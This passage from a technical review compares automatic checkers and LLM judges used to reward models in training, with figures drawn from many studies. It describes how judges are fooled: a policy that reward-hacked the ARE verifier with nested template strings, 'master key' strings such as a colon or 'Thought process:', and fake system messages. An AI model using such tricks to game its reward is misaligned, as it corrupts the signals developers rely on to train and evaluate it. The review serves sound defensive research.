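| CompassVerifier-32B (2025) | 94.2 | 89.8 | 96.8 | 89.4 | 92.6 | 87.9 |

A checker that rejected everything would score 50% on the main set, so Math-Verify is almost useless on text. On the hard set, rejecting everything would score 70.9%, because 709 of the 1,000 responses are wrong. GPT-4o's 72.6% is only 1.7 points better than that, and Math-Verify's higher score doesn't make it the better checker for ordinary responses. Still, where a rule applies, it can compete with even a large judge. On the hard set, Math-Verify scored 84.5% on numbers and 83.0% on expressions, slightly ahead of gpt-oss-120b's 84.1% and 80.7%.

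The judges often rejected a list of values because its order differed from the reference, although the order didn't matter, or an equivalent formula because the policy hadn't simplified it. Yan and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with five different checkers. The two judges that did well on the benchmark clearly improved the policy's results on mathematics tests, while weak ones could leave it worse than before.

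VerifierBench is harder because Liu and colleagues started from 1.3 million responses and discarded those on which three sizes of Qwen2.5 agreed. CompassVerifier reached 85.0%, 87.5% and 90.8% accuracy with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, compared with 81.1% for GPT-4.1 and 79.1% for DeepSeek-V3. The comparison somewhat favours the trained judges, since every model had to give its verdict without reasoning first. The largest CompassVerifier was right on 95.1% of knowledge questions but only 84.1% of mathematics questions. The other judges did worst on sequences, where every element has to match. None of them had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, above 40% on these.

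*AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) reports the newest results, averaged over four benchmarks: both sets by Yan and colleagues, VerifierBench, and SCI-VerifyBench, a set of science questions. Math-Verify averages 65.8%, and CompassVerifier-32B, the largest trained judge of a year earlier, averages 89.4%. GPT-5.4-Mini, a small commercial model with no special training as a judge, does better, averaging 91.0% with each benchmark's own prompt. The paper's own system, also called AutoVerifier, averages 93.05%.

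AutoVerifier is a hybrid that divides the work differently. Its code can accept, reject or abstain, and GPT-5.4-Mini judges only the responses on which all the code abstains. To build it, Zhao, Shi and Shi ran a judge on 5,000 labelled examples and grouped its recurring errors. GPT-5.5 then proposed a rule for each group, which they adopted as code only if it caused no new errors on those examples. One rule accepts "6.79" without a unit for a reference of 6.79 Nm, but only if the question asks for newton metres. Another compares yes-or-no answers and rejects a final "No" if the reference is "Yes", however persuasive the explanation before it.

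The code decided 32% of the benchmark responses without calling the model, and avoided 149 errors that GPT-5.4-Mini would have made. Rules that reject invalid or self-contradictory outputs contributed most to accuracy. The simpler hybrid lacks this advantage because it sends the responses its rules reject to the judge, which may accept an empty or nonsensical one. There may be little room left for improvement on these benchmarks. Zhao, Shi and Shi hand-checked 80 remaining disagreements with the labels and attributed 53 to annotation errors or ambiguity.

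### Why General-Verifier scores well in one study and poorly in another

General-Verifier had the best recall in the second-look table. Used alone on the mathematics responses that Huang and colleagues collected from the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, it had a precision of 98–99.7% and a recall of 96–98%. On Li and colleagues' VerifyBench, its accuracy was 79.0%, compared with 90.9% for the largest xVerify model. Its recall there was still 93.0%, so its errors were mostly wrong responses that it accepted. Since 45% of the responses were correct, it must have accepted about a third of the wrong ones.

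Unfamiliar subject matter doesn't explain this result, since General-Verifier did worst in mathematics, at 68.8%. Two other differences are more likely explanations. First, Huang and colleagues gave it only the extracted answer, whereas for this result Li and colleagues gave it complete responses, which averaged 4,553 tokens (word fragments) and often contained discarded intermediate results. According to *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026), the work that produced General-Verifier used reference answers of about ten words. Second, Li and colleagues used the prompt written for xVerify with every judge. Trained judges can be very sensitive to prompts. When Liu and colleagues tried the prompt from Yan and colleagues' benchmark, xVerify stopped following instructions altogether, while CompassVerifier-32B, whose training included many prompt variants, lost only about three points.

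Neither paper explains the gap, but the length of the input seems a more likely cause than the prompt. General-Verifier returned usable verdicts with a prompt it was not trained on, and two other small reasoning models that had done well on Huang and colleagues' extracted answers also dropped, to 77% and 82%. One of them had no special training, so the lack of a familiar prompt cannot explain its drop. With a limit of eight output tokens, General-Verifier gave no valid verdicts because it could not finish its reasoning. A developer who adopts a published judge should therefore use the same input format, prompt and output limit as in the published test, or test the judge again.

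### A decision procedure

The answer type determines where to start.

| Reference | First check | What to send to a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Option letter, or yes/no | Match against the allowed options | Only responses without a single clear final choice |
| Number | Numeric comparison, with the criterion's range and units | Answers that the program cannot parse |
| Formula, set or interval | Symbolic comparison | All rejections |
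| Short text | Exact match, to save calls | All rejections |
| Sequence or several parts | Element by element, where the format allows | The rest, preferably to a strong judge |

Math-Verify scored 55.0% on multiple choice, but it is a parser for mathematics. Rules written for option letters do much better. In AutoVerifier, such rules settled 1,016 responses without a recorded error, so Math-Verify's score does not contradict the first row.

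The remaining choices depend on the policy and the budget:

1. Label a few hundred of the policy's own responses, including plenty that the rules reject. Estimate the recall of the rules, and the judge's recall and FPR on the rejections.
2. If the rules accept nearly every correct response, use them alone. Otherwise, estimate how many responses a judge would recover and how many it would wrongly admit. With 5,000 correct and 15,000 wrong responses and rules at 95% recall, even General-Verifier would recover about 215 and admit about 290, so adding it would introduce more errors than it removes.
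3. If too many wrong responses get in, let code reject the clear cases outright, or use a stronger judge. Li and colleagues recommend a further option, which is to pass whatever a general-purpose model accepts to a specialised judge. Requiring both to accept lowers the FPR but also loses some correct answers, and it helps less if the two make the same mistakes.
4. Estimate the cost from the rejections. In the same example with rules at 86% recall, 15,700 of the 20,000 responses, or 79%, would still go to the judge, so a hybrid saves little while the policy is weak. If that is too expensive, a judge that returns a verdict in a few tokens is the first thing to try, since on the benchmark by Li and colleagues the xVerify models scored about as well with eight tokens as with four thousand.

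## Comparing an agent's actions and end state with a reference

A developer who trains an agent to send emails, keep a calendar or edit files has to grade what the agent did as well as what it wrote. Many outcomes can be right. Two emails may confirm the same meeting in different words, and it may not matter whether the agent sent the email before or after it created the calendar entry. But the email has to reach the right person, and the entry has to be on the right day. Side effects count too, so an agent that did everything the user asked but also deleted a contact has failed.

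A checker that compares only the end state with a reference accepts any route to that state, including one where the agent made a mistake and then undid it. A checker can detect the mistake by comparing the agent's actions with a reference list. *ARE* (2025), which introduced Meta Superintelligence Labs' platform for simulated environments, uses lists of actions for this reason and because people find them easier to write and read than a record of every difference between two states.

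### How the ARE verifier works

The ARE verifier grades Gaia2, a benchmark set on a simulated smartphone with 12 apps and 101 tools. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, also offer it as a source of reward for reinforcement learning. Every tool either reads (searching the inbox, for example) or writes (sending an email). For each task, annotators recorded the smallest set of write actions that completes it, and noted which actions depend on which others. The verifier ignores reading, so an agent can look around as much as it likes. It grades the write actions in six steps:

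1. Count the calls. The agent must have used each write tool exactly as often as the reference does. One email too many is a failure, so this step catches most side effects.
2. Sort the reference actions so that each one comes after the actions it depends on. For each in turn, look for an agent action that uses the same tool and is still unmatched.
3. Compare the arguments that must be exact, such as the identifier of the email that the agent replied to.
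4. Give the free text to a judge. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, receives the user's task, the agent's text, the reference text and guidelines for the tool in question. The guidelines for emails, for instance, cover the signature.
5. Check the order. A match counts only if the agent had already carried out every action that this one depends on. Independent actions can come in any order.
6. Check the timing, if the reference sets a delay of more than one second. The action may come up to 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late. If the agent should order a cab 180 seconds after sending a message, anything from 175 to 205 seconds passes.

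The run succeeds only if every reference action has a match. When a task has several turns, the verifier runs after each one, and the next turn starts only if that turn passed.

In an invented example, a user tells an agent, "Reply to Ana's latest email to say that Thursday at 3 pm suits me, and put a one-hour meeting in my calendar. Tell me when you've done both." The reference has three write actions: a reply to email 17, a calendar entry for Thursday from 15:00 to 16:00, and a message to the user, which depends on the other two.

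| Check | Run A: replies, then adds the entry | Run B: adds the entry, then replies | Run C: like run A, but replies to an older email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of calls | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Email identifier | 17, pass | 17, pass | 12, fail |
| Start and end of the meeting | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Text of the reply | "Thursday at 3 works for me." Pass | "Happy to meet at 15:00 on Thursday!" Pass | "Thursday at 3 works for me." Would pass |
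| Message to the user comes last | Pass | Pass | Would pass |
| Verdict | Success | Success | Failure |

Runs A and B produce different emails, and both are acceptable. Run C narrowly fails because it sends Ana the right words as a reply to the wrong email, perhaps in a conversation about something else. A judge that read only the text would accept it.

The verifier would also reject some runs that might satisfy the user. If the agent put the meeting on Friday, noticed the mistake, deleted the entry and created the right one, the run would fail because of the extra calls, even though the calendar would be correct. The verifier accepts differences in wording and in the order of independent steps, but not in the choice of tool. In an example from *ARE*, a run fails because the agent used the Messages app and the reference used the Chats app. Annotators therefore had to write tasks with only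 one correct set of write actions. Real users are rarely so precise, so a developer who trains on their requests would need several references per task or a comparison of end states.

### How accurate it is

To test the verifier, Meta's researchers labelled 450 runs by hand, taken from agents built on various models. For comparison, they gave a judge all the agent's actions and all the criteria in a single prompt.

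| Checker | Agreement with people | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone (Llama 3.3 70B) | 72% | 53% | 83% |
| ARE verifier with Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 99% | 95% |
| ARE verifier with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 98% | 89% |
| ARE verifier with Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 96% | 98% | 89% |

The first row implies that about 31% of the runs were successes and that the judge alone accepted about a third of the failures. The ARE verifier accepted fewer than 1% of the failures with the same model, because a program checks whatever it can and the judge answers one narrow question at a time. Recall was lower with Gemini and Claude, possibly because the researchers had tuned the prompts for Llama. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, and a current model would probably do better alone than Llama did.

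### The exploit, the fix and the tests

In early experiments that used the verifier as a reward, the policy learned to exploit it on search tasks, such as finding the contact with whom the user has the most events. The reference for a search task contains a single write action, the message that gives the answer. No identifier, order or delay has to match, so the verdict depends almost entirely on how the judge interprets that free-text message.

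The policy began to put code-like strings into its messages, and the strings became more complex as training went on. In the example that *ARE* prints, the message announces a result but has a long chain of nested conditions in a template language in place of the contact's name. The judge accepted the message even though it contains no answer. According to *ARE*, such strings overwhelmed the judge. The judge may also have given credit for code that looked as if it would produce the right name.

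The researchers added a second model-judged check that assesses the general "style" of the agent's messages and is the same for every task. They report that it solved the problem and prevented further reward hacking in follow-up experiments. But because this check also relies on a model's judgment, a policy could eventually learn to exploit it too. A few lines of code that reject template markup would be easy to add, and such rules already did well in AutoVerifier, the hybrid checker described earlier.

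*ARE* doesn't state how often the exploit appeared, how quickly it spread, how many messages the style check rejected or how long the follow-up experiments ran. These figures can't be inferred from the 99% precision either, because nothing indicates that any of the 450 runs came from a policy trained against the verifier.

Before testing the verifier on labelled runs, the researchers used a quicker test. They altered the reference actions in ways that should or should not keep the run valid, and checked that the verdict changed only when it should. For the task with Ana's email, a valid alteration would be to reword the reply or swap the first two actions. An invalid one would be to change the email identifier, move the meeting by an hour or leave out the message to the user. These tests need no agent or human labels, so a developer can repeat them after every change to the prompts. As the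 researchers point out, the tests catch only behaviour that somebody thought of, and an altered reference may look unlike anything an agent would do. Few people would have thought to test nested template conditions in advance, for example. *ARE* doesn't report pass rates for these tests, so the only figures for the verifier's accuracy come from the 450 labelled runs.

### Reading the state or looking at the screen

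The ARE verifier has a complete log of actions because the apps are simulated. With real desktop software, a checker usually has to inspect the result, either by reading files and settings with a program or by looking at screenshots. Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *OpenComputer*. They built 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, with about seven success criteria per task. Their programs query an application's own interfaces and databases, or parse the files it saved. Their judge uses the agent's log to pick the steps most likely to show whether a criterion is met, then looks at the screenshots from those steps. It can ask for more if needed. People graded 120 finished runs on the same criteria.

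| Checker | Same verdict as people on the task | Same verdict as people on a criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 113 of 120 (94%) | 97.3% |
| Judge | 95 of 120 (79%) | 92.2% |

A five-point gap on single criteria becomes a 15-point gap on whole tasks, because misjudging one criterion can reverse the verdict on a task. Serious mistakes can also be barely visible on the screen. An agent may type two values into one spreadsheet cell when they belong in two adjacent cells, or format the wrong selection. A screenshot looks about right, but a program that reads the cells finds the error. Judges had even more trouble with terminal windows, where the evidence had often scrolled out of view.

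The comparison favours the programs partly because Wei, Ma and colleagues had already repaired them. They ran an agent on 450 simple tasks, had a language model grade the results, and examined the 159 tasks where the model and the program disagreed. The program was wrong in 76, and an automated procedure fixed 68 of these. Before the repairs, the programs agreed with people on about 102 of the 120 tasks, only seven more than the judge. Most of their final lead of 18 tasks therefore came from repairs prompted by a model's verdicts. Developers who never check such programs against a second grader can expect agreement closer to 102 tasks in 120.

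Second, the benchmark leaves out 17 tasks that no program could check completely, such as those where the checker has to see whether an arrow in a diagram connects two particular boxes. A judge with screenshots may well work better for these. For anything an application stores in readable form, the evidence supports using a program.

### Why judges approve too many runs

Models that judge an agent's run tend to err on the side of approval. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, call this agreement bias. They tested multimodal models, which take images as well as text, from more than 13 families on web, desktop and robot tasks. In the worst cases the models detected only 50% of failed runs (a false positive rate, or FPR, of 50%). They often gave reasons for the wrong verdict. The bias persisted across more than 28 prompt templates, and a majority vote over several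 verdicts helped little. The bias was worse when the judge could answer only "success" or "failure", the simplest format for a reward. One of the affected judges had a recall above 90%, so a developer who looked only at recall would have missed the problem.

These judges had no reference, but giving a judge one is not enough to remove the bias. In the test of the ARE verifier, the judge that worked alone had every criterion in its prompt and still accepted about a third of the failures.

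Andrade and colleagues reduced the bias by splitting the judgment into two steps. The model first sees only the task and the opening screenshot and describes what a successful run should look like, which gives it a rough reference before the agent's actions can influence it. It then judges the actual run with this description in its prompt. This raised the detection of failures by up to 25 percentage points and accuracy by up to 14. Feedback from the improved judge during a run also raised agents' task completion by 9 points on a set of web tasks and 5 points on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. But even with the full 25-point gain, a judge that had missed half of all failures would still approve a quarter of them, which is a high error rate for a judge used as a reward.

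### Judges that gather their own evidence

Judges sometimes give wrong verdicts because evidence is missing. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, took runs that judges had graded correctly and showed the judges the same runs with less detail. Merging several steps into one turned 31.0% of the correct verdicts into wrong verdicts or abstentions. The figure was 30.9% when part of the run appeared as the work of a second agent, with only its result visible, and 20.3% when most of the earlier history was missing. Restoring the hidden steps recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts. When judges that answered directly lost a correct verdict, they mostly gave a wrong one, while judges that first had to list their evidence abstained more often. Giving abstentions a reward of 0 in training would penalize the policy for evidence that the judge didn't receive.

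In *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the judge can request more evidence before it decides. The judge, a small model of 1 to 4 billion parameters, turns the task into three to five criteria and uses the agent's action history and last screenshots to mark each one as met, violated or uncertain. It accepts the run if all criteria are met and rejects it if any is violated. Otherwise it sends the uncertain criteria to a second model, the probe, which operates the agent's computer for up to 15 steps and returns screenshots. The judge can use the probe up to twice.

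The level of detail in the judge's request can affect whether the probe can check the end state. In one task, which was to disable a presentation setting, the probe checked the setting in two steps when the criterion also named the menu containing it. When the criterion named only the setting, the probe took nine steps and never found it.

The reference is used to train this judge but is never part of its input. Each benchmark has a program that checks the end state, and the judge's reward depends on agreeing with that program.

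| Judge's verdict | Without the probe | With the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| None | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Suppose the judge would be right with probability q if it answered at once and with probability r after using the probe. The probe is worth using if

0.7r − 0.3(1 − r) > q − 0.7(1 − q), which simplifies to r > 1.7q − 0.4

If the probe is certain to settle the matter, r is 1, and a judge that is less than about 82% sure should use it.

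Wang and colleagues could not train the judge with GRPO because it needs several attempts at judging the same end state. They get only one attempt per end state, since the probe may alter it and running the agent again may not reproduce it. They instead compare rewards across different end states.

The next table shows the judges' percent agreement with the benchmarks' checking programs. The judge was trained only on OSWorld tasks, so the mobile and web tasks were new to it. All three judges could use a probe.

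| Judge | OSWorld (desktop) | MobileWorld (mobile) | WebArena-Verified (web) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, with examples in the prompt | 81.40 | 66.25 | 58.50 | 68.72 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, no special training | 73.73 | 73.50 | 61.50 | 69.58 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained as a judge | 82.00 | 77.50 | 62.75 | 74.08 |

The trained judge does as well as GPT-5.4 on desktop tasks, and its overall lead comes from the other two benchmarks. The probe clearly improves the trained judge, whose agreement on OSWorld was 74.09% without it. Still, more than a third of the judge's verdicts on web tasks were wrong.

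Wang and colleagues used the trained judge as the reward when training a 4-billion-parameter policy on 206 OSWorld tasks, then tested the policy on these and 74 others. The share of tasks it solved at least once in four attempts rose modestly, from 43.93% to 47.14%. With a judge that had no special training, the share rose to 45.71%. These gains amount to nine and five more tasks out of 280, so some of the difference could be luck.

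During this training, the judge agreed with the checking programs 81.4% of the time. Its false negative rate was only 4.6%, so most of its errors must have been accepting failed runs, which fits the bias that Andrade and colleagues describe. It tried to use the probe for only about 4% of verdicts, so the rewards were still based almost entirely on the action history and screenshots.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, rely on tests much more heavily. Their system checks work done mainly on the command line, and it splits the job among several instances of a language model:

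- One derives the acceptance criteria from the task and basic data about the starting state. It sees neither the agent's actions nor its claims, so the agent can't persuade it to accept an easier goal.
- Others devise a test for each criterion, run it in a captured copy of the end state, and review whether the test was adequate.
- An ordinary program combines the results. A test that crashes counts for nothing, and the agent's own log is never enough for acceptance.

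Each verdict comes with its tests, which a person can run again.

Sun and colleagues used this system to pick the best of five recorded runs for each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. For 36 tasks, some runs had passed and others had failed. The system picked a passing run for 30 of these tasks, and a judge that used the same model but read only the transcripts did so for 24. Published results for the transcript method with a different model correspond to about 28. A tie for first place counted as a success if any of the tied runs passed. The system has only a handful of verdict levels, so it is more likely to produce ties than the transcript judge, which gives finely graded scores. Its real lead may therefore be smaller than six tasks.

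The six misses show how testing can go wrong. For two tasks, the system accepted a failed run because its tests relied on files the agent had left behind. For two others, it rejected the only passing run after reading a clause of the task too literally. For the remaining two, it couldn't run the decisive test, in one case because the test required an image model that wasn't available.

The system also rejected a run that the benchmark had given full marks. The task was to write a fast routine that finds the largest eigenvalue of a small matrix and the corresponding eigenvector. The system tried 4,083 inputs and found one for which the eigenvector was wrong. The benchmark's correctness tests reset the random seed each time, so they used only one matrix of each size. Sun and colleagues call the solution reward hacking. The failing matrix has entries of around 10^23, so "numerical bug" may be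 a fairer description, although the agent's own stress test had shown a similar failure before the agent delivered the code. Either way, a policy trained on the benchmark's scores would have received the full reward for faulty code.

Sun and colleagues attached the system to a working agent, which could then correct its mistakes before it finished. The agent solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 63 without the system, but took about ten times as long. They have not used the system as a reward in training. If grading thousands of runs per training step is similarly slow, a developer could still use the system to audit a sample of the runs that a faster judge has accepted.

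## Empty and formulaic answers that judges accept

The template code fooled the ARE verifier on one kind of task, but much simpler strings, such as a single colon, fool many judges on almost any kind of question. A colon never answers the question, so a judge's false positive rate (FPR) for it is the share of questions on which the judge accepts it.

### Ten master keys on five test sets

Zhao and colleagues tested ten of these master keys: a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the words for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They gave each one as the complete response to every question in five test sets. Three sets are mathematical: GSM8K (1,319 grade-school problems), MATH (5,000 high-school problems) and AIME (933 olympiad-level problems from 1983 to 2024). The other two consist of 6,000 questions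 from Multi-subject RLVR and 5,000 from NaturalReasoning, which both cover a wide range of subjects.

General-purpose judges received the question, the response and the reference, and had to reply YES or NO with no explanation. Their prompt required a NO if the solution was "unclear, incomplete, or ambiguous", which describes all ten strings. Specially trained judges used their own prompts.

| Judge | Average FPR | Worst FPR | Where the worst rate occurred |
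|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | Blank space, AIME |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | "Thought process:", GSM8K; "Solution", AIME |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
| Omni-Judge (specially trained) | 14.3% | 54.1% | "Thought process:", Multi-subject RLVR |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | "Solution", MATH |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | Blank space, MATH |
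| General-Verifier (specially trained) | 9.7% | 87.0% | "Thought process:", AIME |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
| Multi-sub RM (specially trained) | 1.1% | 11.5% | Blank space, NaturalReasoning |

Acceptance rates vary widely across the 50 combinations of string and test set that each average covers. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% of master keys on Multi-subject RLVR but 28.2% on AIME. Among the mathematical sets, o1 accepted 17.6% on GSM8K but only 0.4% on AIME. General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of AIME problems but "Solution" on only 0.1%. A policy needs only one string that works to fool the judge, so the highest acceptance rate is often more informative than the average.

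Accuracy on ordinary responses predicts these rates as poorly as kappa does. Zhao and colleagues measured accuracies of 94.3% for Qwen2.5-72B and 94.2% for GPT-4o on the main set of the VerifyBench by Yan and colleagues, but Qwen2.5-72B accepts master keys more than four times as often as GPT-4o.

Small changes in wording also affect how often a judge accepts an empty answer. On GSM8K, GPT-4o accepted "Solution" in 40.1% of cases, "Solution:" in 36.6% and "The solution" in 7.6%. It accepted "Let's do this step by step.", which was not among the ten strings, in half of all cases. The ten are therefore a sample, and a different set would probably be accepted more often. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic checkers, cites a study in which strings tailored to a judge had an FPR above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. The review calls this an upper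 bound. More realistic additions to a response reached an FPR of 27.5–58% on judges built on Llama and at most 23% on those built on Qwen or Gemma.

### Judge size and the self-solving hypothesis

Zhao and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The smallest model accepted the fewest master keys. The acceptance rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

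The smallest model is still useless as a judge, because its agreement with people on ordinary responses was hardly better than chance (a kappa of 0.10). A judge can have a low FPR simply because it accepts few responses. *Checking the Checkers* reports a milder example, in which AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical solutions, accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses in one test but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. In the master-key experiment, the sizes from 7 to 14 billion parameters look best, with kappas of 0.80 and 0.88, and they accepted comparatively few master keys.

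Zhao and colleagues offer a hypothesis for why the largest models wrongly accept more answers. They noticed that Claude 4 sometimes solved the question itself and compared the reference with its own solution, instead of with the response as instructed. If the two matched, it said YES, whatever the response contained. They suggest that large Qwen2.5 models do this too. Under their hypothesis, models with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters accept too much because they can detect a rough similarity between two texts but can't check the details.

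As partial support, they removed the question from the prompt, which leaves the judge nothing to solve. They also ran a version in which the judge wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In that version, it judged each response five times, and the majority verdict counted. The table shows average FPRs in percent.

| Test set | 7B, verdict only | 7B, reasoning | 7B, no question | 72B, verdict only | 72B, reasoning | 72B, no question |
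|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 12.8 | 87.6 | 0.7 | 87.6 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| MATH | 22.1 | 51.6 | 6.1 | 78.7 | 81.0 | 2.8 |
| AIME | 3.9 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 54.0 | 38.1 | 0.0 |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 9.0 | 34.6 | 0.2 | 51.4 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| NaturalReasoning | 15.2 | 23.9 | 2.3 | 62.3 | 34.5 | 50.1 |

The larger model's errors on mathematics nearly disappeared when the question was withheld, as the hypothesis predicts. The results with reasoning also support the hypothesis, although Zhao and colleagues do not use them to argue for it. A judge that solves questions itself should be fooled most often on easy ones, because its own solution will match the reference. When the 7-billion-parameter model was allowed to reason, its FPR rose to 87.6% on grade-school problems and 51.6% on MATH but barely changed on AIME. With reasoning, the FPRs of the 72-billion-parameter model and two Llama 3 models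 follow the same order across the three datasets.

However, the hypothesis was meant to explain why large judges accept more when they reply with a single word. A model that may write only YES or NO can't work through an olympiad problem first, yet Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Solution" on 90.9% of AIME problems. It may recognise the right answer to a familiar problem without working it out, which would be a weaker form of the same behaviour. But Llama-3-70B, also limited to one word, accepted slightly more on AIME (89.1%) than on GSM8K (83.4%), although it must have known fewer of the AIME answers. And on NaturalReasoning, Qwen2.5-72B still accepted half of the master keys when it was given no question, so something other than self-solving must produce those errors.

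One possible explanation is that the judge uses the reference to fill in what the response leaves out. Huang and colleagues print the reasoning of a small judge asked to compare the reference 0.3 with a response that was only an opening brace, "{". The judge copied the value from the reference, described the response as a set containing the single element 0.3, and accepted it after deciding that such a set is equivalent to the number.

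A wrong reference would help separate the two explanations. Given a master key and a wrong reference, a judge that solves the question should output NO, because the reference contradicts its own solution, while a judge that copies the reference into the gap should still output YES. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) comes close to this experiment. It replaced the references of factual questions with incorrect names and found that a broad set of judges graded much less reliably, because they disregarded references that conflicted with their own knowledge. Prompting them to follow the reference did not solve the problem. This makes it more plausible that judges bring in their own answers, but the study used real candidate answers. The experiment still has to be done with master keys, as does a count of how often a judge's written reasoning contains its own solution.

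### Thirteen patterns on 471 problems

Huang and colleagues tested a wider range of worthless answers on 471 problems from DeepscaleR. They defined 13 types of pattern and drew one example of each type at random for every problem. Some, like master keys, have no content, such as a lone symbol or 1,000 random characters. Others contain a claim of correctness, such as "Correct. This can be proven by applying the following theorems", or text made to look like a message from the system that runs the judge. The rest include single words such as "True", hidden comments in web markup, and a prewritten verdict that the judge might copy.

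The table shows the percentage of problems on which each judge accepted three of the patterns, and the average over all 13. The last two judges are discriminative, meaning they are trained to give a verdict without writing any reasoning. All others are generative.

| Judge | Lone symbol | Claim to be correct | False system message | Average of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 44.4 | 77.9 | 41.6 | 23.7 |
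| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, fine-tuned for judging | 29.5 | 27.6 | 32.5 | 18.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 23.6 | 25.5 | 1.7 | 12.3 |
| General-Verifier | 5.9 | 28.5 | 1.5 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3 | 7.6 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 1.2 |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| xVerify-0.5B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

A rate of 0.2% is one problem out of 471. The smaller xVerify model accepted almost none of these answers with a third of the parameters of the judges at the top of the table, so a judge doesn't have to be large to resist them. Fine-tuning made the small DeepSeek-R1 model more accurate on ordinary responses but easier to fool. Specialising in mathematics also seems to make a judge easier to fool. Qwen2.5-Math-72B averaged 12.0%, ten times the rate of the general model of the same size.

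Huang and colleagues conclude that all generative judges are highly vulnerable. Their figures support this for most of the small and mathematical models, but Qwen2.5-72B was not much worse than xVerify-3B except on false system messages. They say xVerify is resistant because it writes no reasoning that a misleading answer could steer, and because it was trained only to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

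The master-key results suggest that omitting reasoning is not enough to make a judge robust. Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B also gave their verdicts directly in those tests, yet they accepted most of the master keys. Multi-sub RM, which had been trained to answer only YES or NO, did far better. The robust judges were all trained to give direct verdicts. Neither study trained one model on the same examples both with and without reasoning, so the training data could account for part of the difference.

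### Why the two studies disagree about Qwen2.5-72B

With the question in the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B accepted a blank space, full stop, comma or colon on 70–87% of MATH problems in tests by Zhao and colleagues. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the same model accepted lone symbols on only two of 471 problems (0.4%). The effect of model size also differed between the studies. Qwen2.5-72B was fooled over five times as often as Qwen2.5-7B in Zhao and colleagues' master-key tests, but about a third as often on average across the 13 patterns Huang and colleagues tested.

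The set-ups differ in several ways. Huang and colleagues describe the prompt they used for their accuracy tests, and presumably they used the same one for the probes.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question in the prompt | Yes | No, for judges without special training |
| Label on the response | "Solution Process" | "Extracted Answer" |
| Instruction about bad responses | NO if unclear, incomplete or ambiguous | 0 if nonsensical, such as a random string |
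| Judge's output | One word | Reasoning, then a boxed 0 or 1 |
| Symbols | Blank space, full stop, comma, colon | Several, including a comma, braces and an asterisk |

Whether the judge sees the question explains most of the gap. When Zhao and colleagues left the question out, the average for the four symbols on MATH fell from 78% to 3%, close to the 0.4%. Reasoning does not explain the gap, since Qwen2.5-72B still accepted 81.0% of master keys on MATH when it could reason and had the question. Randomness in the judge's output is also an unlikely cause, because both studies generally had such models pick the most probable output.

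The labels may explain some of what remains. "Thought process:" could pass for the beginning of a solution, but it makes little sense as an extracted answer. Both studies also inserted their strings directly into the prompt, without first using a program to extract an answer. In a real training run, a program that passes on only boxed answers would find none in "Thought process:", and the result would depend on how it handles an empty answer.

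A judge that doesn't see the question can still accept empty or formulaic answers. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, reused the 471 problems and the prompt without the question, and tested one fixed string per pattern. Qwen2.5-7B accepted "{" on 69% of problems and "Thought process:" on 86%. When Zhao and colleagues had omitted the question, the same model accepted "Thought process:" on only 12% of MATH problems. The two studies used different problems and differently worded prompts, and only one of the prompts leaves room for reasoning. No experiment has varied these differences one at a time.

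The 8.3% that Qwen2.5-7B scored on lone symbols in the table above is an average over several symbols, so it can be consistent with the 69% for a brace. If there were six symbols and the judge accepted only the brace, a 69% rate for the brace would give an average of about 11%. Lyu and colleagues found differences of up to 67 percentage points between a single string and the average for its pattern. Qwen2.5-72B might also accept some strings more often than its 0.4% average, but with only two acceptances in 471, the difference is probably small. More importantly, the 0.4% doesn't cover "Thought process:" or "Solution", which were not among the 13 patterns.

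A single acceptance rate per model is therefore close to meaningless. Published rates for Qwen2.5-72B range from 0% to 97%, depending on the prompt, the string and the problems. The highest was for "Let's solve this problem step by step." on GSM8K when the judge reasoned. Reviews tend to report only the averages, as *Checking the Checkers* does with the 66.8%. A reader of that figure may reject a judge that would have been sound with another prompt. The opposite mistake is worse, because a developer may rely on the 1.2% and then add the question to the prompt because the task requires it.

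### Judges released in 2026

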